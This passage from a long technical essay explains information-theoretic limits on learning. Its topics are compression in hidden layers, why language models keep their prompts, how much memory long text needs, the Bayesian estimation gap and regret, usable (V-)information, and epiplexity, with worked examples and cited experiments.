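Within these limits they trained 375 networks on four data sets. A large majority of experiments showed compression, with the estimated information at the end of training at least 25% below its peak. In one network that learned to recognise handwritten digits, the last hidden layer ended with slightly more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. Its units had apparently settled into about one pattern per digit, and the network was right 96.8% of the time.

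But networks that compressed more were not reliably more accurate. Nothnagel and Geiger calculated 19 rank correlations between a layer's information about the input and the network's accuracy, one for each combination of data set, architecture and layer. Networks with less information tended to be less accurate in 12 of these and more accurate in four, all statistically significant. Two of the 12 came from layers slightly too wide for reliable estimates. Since I(X;Z) includes both relevant and irrelevant information, a layer can lower it by discarding either irrelevant detail or information the task needs.

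These networks are tiny by current standards. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) studied nine larger image networks using a quantity that is easier to measure than mutual information. They trained a linear decoder to reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from the layer's output. Among layers whose filters cover more than one pixel, the R² of the reconstruction was close to 1 in the first layer and, in seven of the nine networks, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 in the last.

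A layer's width explained R² better than its depth did. Spiridonov and colleagues counted how many independent directions account for 98% of the variance in the input patches. When a layer had more output channels than that, R² was near 1 at any depth. A low R² does not prove that the information is gone, because more flexible decoders recovered more of the input from the narrow layers. It also doesn't show that the networks lost information about the label, since the decoder had to reconstruct the whole patch.

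### Language models keep their prompts

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, contains many operations that map different inputs to the same output when applied to arbitrary vectors. But a language model receives only sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes this distinction and treats language models as invertible for these inputs.

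Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely give different final states. The final state here is the list of activations at the prompt's last token, from which the model predicts the next one. The proof has three steps:

1. The distance between the final states of two prompts is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume.
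2. For any two prompts, some choice of parameters separates them, so the distance is not zero everywhere. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the parameters that merge any pair at all still form a set with no volume. Random initialisation has zero probability of landing in it.
3. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of parameters, but it cannot squash a region with volume into a set without volume. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

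The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, exact real numbers and a random starting point. Someone could still build a model with collisions on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same initial vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues then searched for collisions in six language models. They compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. For two of the models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. They found no collisions among the resulting pairs, more than 343 billion per model. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt one token at a time, by testing candidate tokens until the resulting state matches the observed one. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from the states of GPT-2 Small, in an average of 28 seconds each. The algorithm needs the states at every position,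 and finding an efficient method that uses only the final state is still an open problem.

If each prompt produces a different final state, then I(X;Y|Z) is zero for any target, including the next token. The model's entire KL gap is then reading error, which here means error in the last step from final state to probabilities. In this case, the data processing inequality sets no lower limit on the loss beyond H(Y|X).

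The theorem applies equally to an untrained transformer with random weights, so we can't infer much from it about how good a model is. The untrained transformer's final state has all the prompt's information about the next token, but its forecasts are worthless. Training therefore rearranges the information so that the last step can use it, rather than adding information about the prompt to the final state.

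### Noise, rounding and narrow layers

The inequality does constrain a learner that cannot keep all its inputs apart. If Z has a finite number of possible values, then

I(Z;Y) ≤ H(Z) ≤ log(number of possible values),

so the representation loses at least I(X;Y) − H(Z). A layer of ten binary units, for example, can have at most 10 bits of information about anything.

The actual loss may be much larger than this minimum. In the Gaussian example, the input has exactly 1 bit of information about the target Y. The input's sign also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the bound gives a minimum loss of zero for a learner that keeps only the sign. But the sign has just 0.485 bits of information about Y, because it doesn't distinguish a large positive input from one barely above zero.

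Noise limits how much information a representation can carry, even when its values are continuous. If a unit's signal has three times the variance of the Gaussian noise added to it, its output carries at most ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit about the input, and therefore at most 1 bit about the target. The noise hides the fine differences that would otherwise let a single real number identify any input.

Every computer rounds its numbers, so the theorem about language models describes an idealisation. Suppose a final state consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so that it holds at most 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes up to 17 bits, so once prompts are longer than about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than states, and some prompts must share a state. Most prompts of that length would be meaningless strings, so a search among ordinary texts is unlikely to find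 two that share a state.

Coarser rounding can produce collisions between real prompts. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) rounded the activations of LLaMA-3 and Qwen models. He found no collisions in full precision or with 8 bits per activation, but with 4 bits a small number of prompts collided, mostly in the deeper layers. For the pairs of prompts that are hardest to tell apart, the distance the state moves per changed token shrank as prompts got longer, so less rounding could make them collide.

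Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits and found no collisions between prompts. A model with rounded weights can still produce finely graded activations, which keep the prompts distinct.

### Forgetting the distant past

A forecaster who uses only the last p values of a series has a representation too, and its loss has a simple form. By the chain rule, Catt shows that cutting the history to p values loses exactly

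I(Y; older values | last p values),

the information that the dropped past has about the target when the recent past is already known. Old values can be strongly related to the target and still cost nothing to drop. If each value depends on the past only through the value before it, a window of one loses nothing.

In Catt's simulated monthly series, each value depends on the values 1, 12 and 13 months earlier, plus Gaussian noise. The current value gives 0.144 nats of information about the next month's value, and the full history gives 0.655. A forecaster who keeps only the current value therefore loses 0.511 nats, most of the available information. Keeping the latest 13 months avoids this loss because they include every value the next one depends on.

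In text, no short window is known to be sufficient, and measured entropy keeps falling as context grows. A model that reads a long text needs a memory, and the size of that memory limits how much of the earlier text can influence later predictions.

In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) asked how fast that memory has to grow. They cut a block of L tokens into two parts and estimated the mutual information between the first part, X, and the second, Y. This differs from the more familiar measure, the mutual information between two single tokens a given distance apart, which falls as the distance increases. In an extreme case that Chen and colleagues give, every token in a text is a copy of the first. Any two tokens then share the maximum possible information at any distance, but the two parts of a block share no more than two single tokens do, so a memory of one token is enough.

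To estimate the information in real text, they used the language model LLaMA 3.1 405B in place of the true distribution. The estimate is the model's log loss on the second part without the first, minus its log loss with the first. They also used a second method, which compares the log loss on true continuations with the log loss on continuations shuffled between texts. On books published before 1919 and on Wikipedia, both estimates grew in proportion to a power of the length,

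I(X;Y) ∝ L^β,

over thousands of tokens. The engineer Wolfgang Hilberg had suggested such growth in 1990, with β near 0.5, from texts of up to 100 characters. When Chen and colleagues divided blocks into unequal parts, their fitted values of β ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83. With a β of 0.8, doubling the length of a block multiplies the shared information by 1.74.

The exact exponent is uncertain because the model's errors do not cancel in the difference between its two losses. Chen and colleagues think their estimates of β are too low because the model captures long-range dependence less well than short-range. Two other models, a smaller LLaMA and DeepSeek V3, gave lower estimates for long blocks.

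They define a model's history state as the smallest set of stored numbers that, together with the current token, determines the model's predictions for all later tokens. In an ordinary transformer, this is the key-value cache, which stores vectors for every earlier token. In a recurrent network or a state space model such as Mamba, it is a fixed-size state that the model updates after each token.

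Everything the model can use from the first part has to pass through the history state and the current token. By the data processing inequality and the entropy bound, the mutual information between the two parts under the model's own distribution is therefore at most

C × (size of the history state) + log M,

where M is the size of the vocabulary and C is a constant. If the computer stores each number with 16 bits, C is at most 16 bits. With exact real numbers there would be no such bound, so Chen and colleagues also give proofs that assume limited precision in other ways, for example that nearby states must lead to similar uncertainty about later tokens.

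It follows directly that a model's history state must grow at least as fast as L^β to match the mutual information of real text at every length, which is their L²M condition. A transformer meets the condition without getting bigger, because its cache grows in proportion to L. A model with a fixed state does not meet it, and would need a larger state for longer texts. Because β is below 1, a memory that grows more slowly than a transformer's could be enough, but Chen and colleagues leave open how to design one. They also stress that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a model with ample memory can still predict badly.

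They first tested the idea on artificial sequences of Gaussian numbers, built so that the information between two halves grows with length as it does in text. Because the true distribution was known, they could calculate each model's KL gap exactly. They trained GPT-2 transformers and Mamba models on sequences of up to 4,096 steps. GPT-2's gap per step stayed about the same at all lengths. The gap per step of the smaller Mamba models grew with length, and only much larger Mamba models did about as well as GPT-2 on the longest sequences.

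They then trained both kinds of model on blocks of 4,096 tokens from the old books. A GPT-2 with 125 million parameters and a Mamba with 130 million predicted the early tokens about equally well, but GPT-2 was better at the later ones. Its average log loss was 2.977 nats per token, and Mamba's was 3.111. A Mamba with 790 million parameters beat a GPT-2 with 355 million on early tokens, but the two were about equal on late ones. Chen and colleagues point out that Mamba's computation grows only in proportion to length, so a larger Mamba may still need less computation than a smaller transformer.

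The results follow the pattern the condition predicts, but the entropy bound is unlikely to be the cause at these lengths. One of the fitted curves for text is 2.01 × L^0.79 nats, or about 2,100 bits for 4,096 tokens. Even a small Mamba model's state contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, enough to store millions of bits. The smaller models probably had room for the information but did not learn to store the right parts of the past or read them back accurately.

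## How close can a learner get with finite training data?

Only a learner that uses the true conditional probabilities can reach the floor H(Y|X). A real learner has to estimate them from examples, which on average always leaves a gap that is itself a mutual information.

Let θ stand for everything unknown about the relationship between the input x and the target y, so that knowing θ would give the probabilities p(y|x,θ). We place a prior on θ, a distribution over its plausible values before we see any data. Given θ, the n examples in the training set Dₙ are independent of each other and come from the same source as the test case. We also assume that the inputs alone provide no information about θ.

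The learner's input is now the pair (X, Dₙ), so its floor is H(Y|X,Dₙ). By the definition of conditional mutual information,

I(Y;θ|X,Dₙ) = H(Y|X,Dₙ) − H(Y|X,θ,Dₙ).

Someone who knows θ has nothing more to learn from the training set, so the last term is just H(Y|X,θ). Therefore

best expected log loss = H(Y|X,Dₙ) = H(Y|X,θ) + I(Y;θ|X,Dₙ).

The first term on the right is the floor for a learner that knows θ, and the second is the estimation gap. Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, define the minimum excess risk for any loss as the best expected loss with the training data minus the best expected loss with θ known. For log loss, the minimum excess risk equals the estimation gap.

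To reach the lowest expected log loss, a learner must average p(y|x,θ) over all values of θ, weighted by their probability given the training data. Any other forecast raises the expected loss by its KL divergence from this average.

In the binary example, suppose there is an even chance that someone wired the report backwards, so it is either right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time. Here θ is the wiring. Without training examples, the report is useless and the gap is 0.531 bits. After one example, the learner is 90% sure of the wiring, so it should assign a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% to the value implied by the report under the more likely wiring. The gap falls to 0.211 bits, then to 0.120 after two examples and 0.060 after three.

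These are averages over the prior, so a learner can do better for a particular θ. A learner that always assumes the same wiring has no gap when that wiring is correct and a gap of 2.54 bits when it is wrong. Its average gap is 1.27 bits, more than twice the 0.531 bits of a learner that accounts for its uncertainty about the wiring.

### The total cost of learning

Suppose the learner has to predict each training target before seeing it. By the chain rule, its gaps add up to the information that the whole training set has about θ:

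I(Y₁;θ|X₁) + I(Y₂;θ|X₂,D₁) + … + I(Yₙ;θ|Xₙ,Dₙ₋₁) = I(θ;Dₙ).

*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* interprets this to mean that even the best learner incurs one nat of excess loss for each nat of information it gains about θ. In the wiring example, the first four gaps add up to 0.922 bits. The total can never exceed 1 bit, because that is the entropy of θ.

Statisticians call this sum cumulative risk or regret. In data compression it is called redundancy, the extra code length due to not knowing the source. *Mutual Information, Metric Entropy, and Risk in Estimation of Probability Distributions* (Haussler and Opper, 1996) lists these and adds a financial version, the loss in the logarithm of an investor's wealth.

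Xu and Raginsky prove that, under the assumptions above, the gap never increases as the training set grows. The gap after n examples is therefore at most the average gap, I(θ;Dₙ)/n.

### A coin of unknown bias

Let θ be a coin's probability of heads, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The learner sees only the earlier flips. After k heads in n flips, its best forecast for the probability of heads on the next flip is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is known as Laplace's rule. Someone who knew θ would still lose 0.5 nats per flip, averaged over the prior. The table gives the extra loss of a learner that does not know θ.

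| Flips seen (n) | Total gap so far (nats) | Gap on the next flip (nats) | 1/(2n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1931 | – |
| 1 | 0.193 | 0.1365 | 0.5000 |
| 10 | 0.854 | 0.0385 | 0.0500 |
| 100 | 1.900 | 0.0048 | 0.0050 |
| 1,000 | 3.037 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

For large n, the total is close to ½ ln n − 0.419 nats. The ½ ln n term arises, roughly, because n flips let us estimate the bias to within about 1/√n. We can therefore distinguish about √n values of the bias, and the logarithm of √n is ½ ln n.

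After n flips, the gap on the next flip is about 1/(2n) nats for nearly every coin. The estimate of the coin's bias θ has an error δ with variance about θ(1 − θ)/n, and a small error adds about δ²/(2θ(1 − θ)) nats to the expected log loss. Averaging over δ replaces δ² with its variance, so the factor θ(1 − θ) cancels.

After 1,000 flips, the learner has lost about 500 nats to chance and 3 to not knowing the bias. Kelly's gambler would also lose about 3 nats over 1,000 games if he did not know how reliable his wire was, because whether each message is right is like the flip of a coin with unknown bias. He would end up with about 1/21 as much capital (as a geometric mean) as a gambler who knew the bias from the start.

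### More parameters

If θ consists of d numbers and the probabilities depend on them smoothly, each number contributes about as much regret as the coin's bias. *Information-theoretic asymptotics of Bayes methods* (Clarke and Barron, 1990) showed that a Bayesian learner's total regret approaches (d/2) ln n plus a constant. The gap on the next example is therefore about d/(2n), as Xu and Raginsky confirm. Reducing it to 0.01 nats takes about 50 examples per parameter. *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) obtained a comparable result for sources that change over time and produce dependent observations.

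The smoothness matters. Suppose the input is uniform between 0 and 1, and the label shows whether it exceeds an unknown threshold, also uniform. This model has one parameter and no noise, but its gap after n examples is 1/(n + 2) nats, about twice the coin's. For noise-free yes-or-no labels, Xu and Raginsky show that the total is no more than d ln n + 1, where d is now the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the possible rules can label in every combination. For thresholds, d is 1.

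Many real problems, such as learning a smooth curve of unknown shape, have no fixed number of parameters, because there are always finer details to learn. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, associate such problems with information that grows as a power of the amount of data rather than as its logarithm. If that information grows in proportion to √n, the gap falls as 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as much data. For text, the rate at which loss falls with more data may depend on the statistics of the language, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) proposes.

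The mutual information is hard to calculate in complicated problems, so Jeon and Van Roy bound it using rate–distortion theory. Let R(ε) be the least information about θ that allows forecasts within ε nats of those made with the exact θ. A learner can aim for that approximation and ignore finer details, so its average gap over n examples is at most R(ε)/n + ε, for any ε. The average gap is also at least the smaller of R(ε)/n and ε. If we choose ε so that R(ε)/n = ε, the upper bound is only twice the lower one.

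They apply the method to logistic regression, where the log-odds of a binary target are a weighted sum of d inputs. With Gaussian inputs and weights, the average gap over n examples is at most

(d/2n) × (1 + ln(1 + n/(4d))).

For 100 weights and 10,000 examples, this is 0.021 nats.

### Guarantees for the worst case

An average over a prior may be little comfort to someone who faces one particular θ. The worst-case version asks for the learner whose largest total regret, over all possible θ, is as small as possible. According to the redundancy-capacity theorem, this smallest worst-case regret is

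C = the largest value of I(θ;Dₙ) that any prior can produce.

C is called the capacity because it equals the capacity of a communication channel that sends θ as the message and receives the data as the signal. Haussler and Opper trace special cases of the theorem to Gallager and to Davisson and Leon-Garcia, and note that the general result follows from earlier work by Le Cam.

The proof is short for a problem without inputs. Multiplying a learner's successive forecasts gives one joint distribution Q over all n outcomes. If the true joint distribution is P_θ, the learner's total regret is D(P_θ‖Q). Let M be the average of P_θ over a prior on θ. IISc's *Lecture-22* gives the "golden formula"

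average of D(P_θ‖Q) = I(θ;Dₙ) + D(M‖Q).

A learner's worst regret over θ is at least its average regret under any prior, which is at least I(θ;Dₙ). The worst regret is therefore at least C, the largest value of I(θ;Dₙ) over all priors. A learner reaches this limit by forecasting with M under the prior that attains C. If its regret exceeded C for some θ, moving a little prior weight to that θ would raise the mutual information above C, which is impossible.

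For a single coin flip, the worst prior is an even choice between a two-headed and a two-tailed coin. It gives a capacity of 0.693 nats, compared with 0.193 nats under the uniform prior. Over many flips, the difference becomes small relative to the total. For large n, the capacity is about ½ ln n − 0.274 nats, which is only 0.145 nats more than the average-case total under the uniform prior.

But the two criteria lead to different learners. Laplace's rule has the smallest average regret under a uniform prior. On a coin that always lands heads, though, its total regret is ln(n + 1), or 6.9 nats after 1,000 flips. Over the same 1,000 flips, the worst-case optimal learner has an expected regret of at most about 3.2 nats for any coin.

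Worst-case guarantees can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose there are a million possible rules and the data would eventually identify the right one. One rule has a prior probability of 99%, and the rest share the other 1% equally. The average total regret is at most the entropy of θ, which is 0.19 nats, whereas the worst-case regret approaches ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats. For an unknown Gaussian mean with no limit on its size, the capacity is infinite, because a wider prior always gives more information. Jeon and Van Roy prefer averages for this reason, arguing that for deep networks, naively choosing the set of possible θ makes worst-case bounds useless, while simple priors give informative bounds.

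### Other losses

The estimation gap also limits the minimum excess risk for other losses. If the gap is G nats and the target lies between −b and b, Xu and Raginsky show that lack of data adds at most 2b²G to the best squared error. For classification error, the increase is at most √(G/2).

After 100 flips of the coin, G is 0.0048 nats. With heads and tails coded as ½ and −½, the bound on the excess squared error is 0.0024, and the true value is 0.0016. The bound on the excess classification error is much looser, at 0.049 compared with a true value of 0.0025. This bound falls as 1/√n, but the true excess falls as 1/n, because a learner predicts the wrong side only if the coin is nearly fair, and the mistake then adds little to the error rate.

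These are upper bounds. Xu and Raginsky left open the problem of finding lower bounds for general losses, and *Rate-Distortion Analysis of Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* addresses it.

### When more data do not help

The gap shrinks in all these examples because the training data resemble the test case. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a problem where it does not shrink. The input is 0 or 1. At input 0 the label is a fair coin flip, and at input 1 it equals a hidden fair bit. All the training examples have input 0, and the test case has input 1. The training data contain no information about the hidden bit, so the gap stays at ln 2 nats for any n. A single training example with input 1 would reveal the bit and eliminate the gap.

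Researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove, and measure it by this mutual information. Young's example shows that the mutual information can differ from the amount that more data would remove.

A small overlap between training and test inputs narrows the gap only slowly. If each training example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having input 1, the gap after 1,000 examples is still 0.25 nats, because there is a 37% chance that none of them had that input.

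More data can even raise the mutual information if the target and the data are not independent given θ. In Young's example, a hidden bit and a target are independent fair bits, and a sensor shows whether they differ. The hidden bit alone gives no information about the target, but combined with the sensor reading it determines the target. The best learner's expected loss is 1 bit both before and after the reading, but afterwards all of it is due to ignorance of the hidden bit.

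### From the ideal learner to a trained network

If the prior describes how problems arise and a neural network has no other source of information about them, the network's average gap cannot be smaller than the ideal Bayesian learner's, so the lower bound applies to trained networks too. The upper bounds, such as d/(2n), apply only if the learner uses the right prior and the right family of models, and combines them correctly.

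Even then, d is the number of parameters in the source, not the number of weights in the network. Jeon and Van Roy compare two problems with the same high-dimensional input, one where the class depends on a single coordinate and another where it depends on all of them. The first should need fewer examples, but analyses based only on the VC dimension of the learner's model give the same guarantee for both.

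*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) divides a trained model's excess loss into three errors, as is standard. Approximation error arises because even the best model in the learner's family differs from the truth, estimation error because the sample is finite, and optimisation error because training does not find the best fit. Optimisation error can be negative, for example if stopping training early prevents overfitting.

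Approximation error can persist even with unlimited data. Suppose a learner assumes that the report in the binary example is right either 50% or 80% of the time, when the true figure is 90%. With enough examples it settles on 80%, which leaves a permanent KL gap of 0.053 bits, even though its own calculation of I(Y;θ|X,Dₙ) falls to zero. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) therefore requires both the prior and the model to be well specified before this quantity can measure ignorance. In some classification problems, a Bayesian learner with a wrong model does not even settle on the best model in its family.

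Jeon and Van Roy also analyse a learner that uses a network of limited width on data generated by an infinitely wide one. For a given computing budget, the best number of parameters is proportional to the amount of data, up to logarithmic factors. This is consistent with Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments on language models.

Practitioners often use ensembles instead of averaging over θ, and estimate the gap from the disagreement between an ensemble's members. That disagreement is not a reliable measure of what more data could achieve. In Young's problem, networks that have learned the correct forecast all put 50% on each value at input 1, so they agree completely even though the gap is ln 2. Young also proves, for a simplified case, that when networks instead fit one data set exactly, their disagreement reflects the scale of their random starting weights. Neither result rules out that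 ensembles forecast well.

Some evidence indicates that ordinary training can match the ideal rates. Jeon and Van Roy cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues, who generated data from a random network with one hidden layer and trained other networks on it with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. With the best width, the number of examples needed grew in line with the theory. The test was favourable because the trained networks had the same form as the source network.

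*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models networks as less efficient than an ideal Bayesian learner. It assumes that a network's loss approaches its limit as 1/N^α, where N is the number of training samples, and converts the result into the number of samples the ideal learner would need. This effective number grows only as N^(1−α). If α were 0.5, giving the network a hundred times more data would be like giving the ideal learner only ten times more.

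## Does the ceiling mean anything for a learner with limited computation?

Suppose a learner has to decide whether an encrypted message is an order or a complaint. The sender used RSA, a cipher with a public key that anyone can use to encrypt and a private key for decrypting. The encrypted message determines the plain text, so it has as much mutual information with the label as the plain text does. With unlimited time, the learner could encrypt possible messages until one matched. Without the private key, a real learner can do little better than the marginal predictor, provided the cipher is secure and the messages are too varied to guess. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to argue for a measure of information that accounts for the learner's computational limits.

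The ceiling is still valid here, because no learner can gain more than I(X;Y). But a learner with limited computation may fall far short of it, and we can't tell how far from the ceiling's value. We can tell only whether unlimited computation would help. If the sender had instead combined the message with a secret random key of the same length, used only once, the encrypted text would be independent of the plain text, so the mutual information would be zero and no amount of computation could recover the label.

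### Information for a restricted family of predictors

Xu and colleagues start from a family V of predictors that the learner is able to use, such as all neural networks of a certain size. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest expected log loss that V can achieve with the input, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can achieve without it. The V-information from X to Y, also called usable information, is the difference:

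I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The definition places one requirement on V, called optional ignorance. If any member of V can output a given forecast, V must also contain a member that outputs that forecast for every input. The learner can then always ignore X, so V-information is never negative.

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information is mutual information. If V contains only Gaussian forecasts with variance ½ and a mean that is linear in the input, the log loss is the squared error plus a constant. V-information is then how much the best linear prediction reduces the expected squared error compared with the best constant prediction, which is R² times the variance of Y. Xu and colleagues call this the unnormalised R².

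Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, use V-information to find shortcuts in data sets. They fine-tuned the language model T5-base to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The full pairs had 0.969 bits of usable information about the answer. The words that both sentences shared had 0.289 bits on their own, although the answer should depend mainly on the words that differ.

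### V-information can exceed mutual information

The best log loss within V is never below H(Y|X), because that floor applies to every predictor. But V-information is a difference between two losses, and a restricted family can also do badly without the input. Subtracting the mutual information gives

I_V(X→Y) − I(X;Y) = [H_V(Y) − H(Y)] − [H_V(Y|X) − H(Y|X)].

The first bracket is the smallest KL gap the family can achieve without the input, and the second is the smallest it can achieve with the input. V-information exceeds mutual information whenever the first gap is larger than the second.

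Suppose Y is a fair bit, X is an exact copy of it, and V can only forecast a 1% or a 99% chance that Y is 1. Without the input, the learner is confidently wrong half the time:

H_V(Y) = ½ × log₂(1/0.99) + ½ × log₂(1/0.01) = 3.33 bits.

With the input, the learner always puts 99% probability on the correct value, so its log loss is 0.01 bits. The V-information is 3.31 bits, although the mutual information is only 1 bit.

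V-information also exceeds mutual information in the Gaussian example, where R² is 0.75 and the mutual information is 0.693 nats. For the linear Gaussian family with variance fixed at ½, the best loss is 1.572 nats without the input and 0.822 with it, so the V-information is 0.75 nats. If Y were measured in a unit one tenth as large, its variance would be 100 and the V-information would be 75 nats, but the mutual information would still be 0.693.

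*Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) correctly describes V-information, or usable information, as neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information. Zhang and colleagues say it is less than mutual information because model families are limited, but this is not true in general. Mutual information is an upper bound on V-information if V contains the marginal predictor, because the gap without the input is then zero. Most classifiers can represent the marginal predictor for a short list of labels. When the target is a whole sentence, the family's best forecast without the input is an imperfect language model, so the upper bound is no longer guaranteed.

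### Why processing can raise it

In the earlier XOR example, the input is two fair bits and the target is their exclusive or, flipped 10% of the time. Let V be logistic regression, which computes the log-odds of the target as a weighted sum of its inputs. No weighted sum of the two bits helps, so its best forecast is always 50% and the V-information is zero. If a preprocessing step computes the exclusive or and passes it to logistic regression, the model can forecast with 90% confidence, and the V-information rises to 0.531 bits. The mutual information is 0.531 bits with or without this step.

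This example satisfies the data processing inequality, which limits mutual information. Processing can still raise V-information if the family V cannot do the processing itself. Processing would not help if, for each predictor in V, the family also contained the one that first applies the processing step and then makes the same forecast, because V could then do with the original input anything it could do with the processed one. For example, if V contains all polynomial-time predictors, those whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, then no polynomial-time processing can raise V-information.

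Processing can increase V-information, although the data processing inequality still holds for mutual information. Researchers agree on this mathematics but describe it in contradictory ways. Xu and colleagues say that V-information violates the inequality, and Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) say the same in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*. Zhang and colleagues, who include Ethayarajh, say there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable.

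V-information also depends on direction. Some functions seem easy to compute but hard to invert, so a polynomial-time learner can predict the output from the input but not the input from the output. Xu and colleagues used this asymmetry in an experiment with videos of two moving handwritten digits. When the digits moved deterministically, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, so it could not be used to order them. V-information, estimated with a neural network that predicted one frame from another, recovered the order of frames less than nine apart.

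### Pseudorandom numbers

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that V-information limits the time a predictor takes to run but not the time needed to find it. They also want to separate the learnable structure in data from the part that looks random. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

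length of the program in bits + expected log loss in bits.

The program's expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy of the data, and the program's length is the epiplexity. A long series of fair coin flips has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every series the same probability. A series that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

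Time-bounded entropy is never below Shannon entropy, since no forecast can beat the entropy of the data. It can be far above it. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. It is secure if no polynomial-time test can tell its output from truly random bits, except with a tiny advantage ε, the difference between the test's chances of accepting the two. The output has at most k bits of Shannon entropy, because it depends only on the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that its polynomial-time entropy is at least

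n − 2 − nε bits.

The proof turns a predictor into a test for randomness. Given any polynomial-time program that assigns probabilities to strings of n bits, the test accepts a string if the program gives it a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^(n−t) strings can pass, and a truly random string passes with probability at most 2^−t. The generator's output therefore passes with probability at most 2^−t + ε, because otherwise the test would distinguish it from a random string. If the program's log loss on that output were far below n, the output would pass much more often. Summing these limits over t from 1 to n gives the bound.

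For example, let a generator stretch 256 bits into a million. An ideal predictor would lose at most 256 bits on the whole string, but a practical one would lose about a million. Now let X be the first 1,000 bits and Y the next one. X almost certainly identifies the seed, so the mutual information is about 1 bit. To use it, though, a learner might have to search through 2^256 seeds, or about 10^77. (The theorem describes what happens as the seed grows, so for a seed of fixed length this is only an illustration.)

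The theorem assumes that secure pseudorandom generators exist, which is true if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no polynomial-time algorithm can invert it with more than a negligible chance of success. Finzi and colleagues assume that this is so even for algorithms given some precomputed advice for each input length. Modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, but no one has proved that they exist.

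*Learning with Simulators* (2026) cites a converse result by Hirahara and Nanashima, who proved that any sequence generated by a time-bounded process is learnable if one-way functions do not exist and some related assumptions hold.

One-way functions also make the order of the data matter. Let x be a random string of n bits, and let f be a one-way function that permutes the n-bit strings. The pair x and f(x) has a Shannon entropy of n bits in either order. A learner that predicts x first loses n bits on x and nothing on f(x), which it can compute. If it predicts f(x) first, it loses n bits on f(x), which looks random, and then more on x, because it cannot invert f. Finzi and colleagues prove that this extra loss grows faster than any multiple of log n.

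This also weakens the link between prediction and code length. A sender can always transmit the pair in n bits, by sending x and letting the receiver compute f(x), even if the pair is stored in the order that is harder to predict. So a short code doesn't guarantee an efficient predictor, although a good predictor always gives a short code. Cryptographers measure how random a source appears by its pseudoentropy, which is at least h bits if no efficient test can distinguish the source from one with h bits of Shannon entropy. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) shows that a version of pseudoentropy based on predicting the next bit matches, up to a constant, the limit for a restricted kind of compression called monotone compression.

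### An experiment with cellular automata

Pseudorandom generators create only apparent randomness. Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to show that computation can also create learnable structure. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules.

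They trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells from the row 48 steps earlier, and measured the results for a test set of 100 million output tokens. The input determines the output, so H(Y|X) is zero for every rule. But the transformers did very differently on the three rules:

- With rule 15, which produces periodic patterns, they soon predicted the output almost perfectly. Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low.
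- With rule 30, which produces chaotic patterns, they made no progress. Time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was low.
- With rule 54, which produces complex but partly regular patterns, the loss fell slowly throughout training. Time-bounded entropy was moderate and epiplexity was high.

These values describe transformers, not computation in general. A few lines of code can apply any of the rules 48 times, using 48 table look-ups per output cell. Even the smallest transformer in the experiment uses thousands of operations per cell. Under the formal definition, the short program would be the best model for all three rules, so time-bounded entropy would be zero and epiplexity very small. Finzi and colleagues mention the fixed architecture as a possible source of error, but expect such errors to be minor in most cases. Their framework also allows a restricted class of models,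 which better describes this experiment.

In another experiment, transformers received a row of 32 cells with the first h cells hidden and were trained to predict the full row after four steps of rule 30. The hidden cells were random, so the floor was about h bits. For h up to 5, the loss did converge to this floor, but the computation required grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the network tried all 2^h possibilities for the hidden cells.

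### Doubts about epiplexity

The theory so far guarantees very little epiplexity. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. They note that this lower bound is far below the power-law growth they estimate for some natural data.

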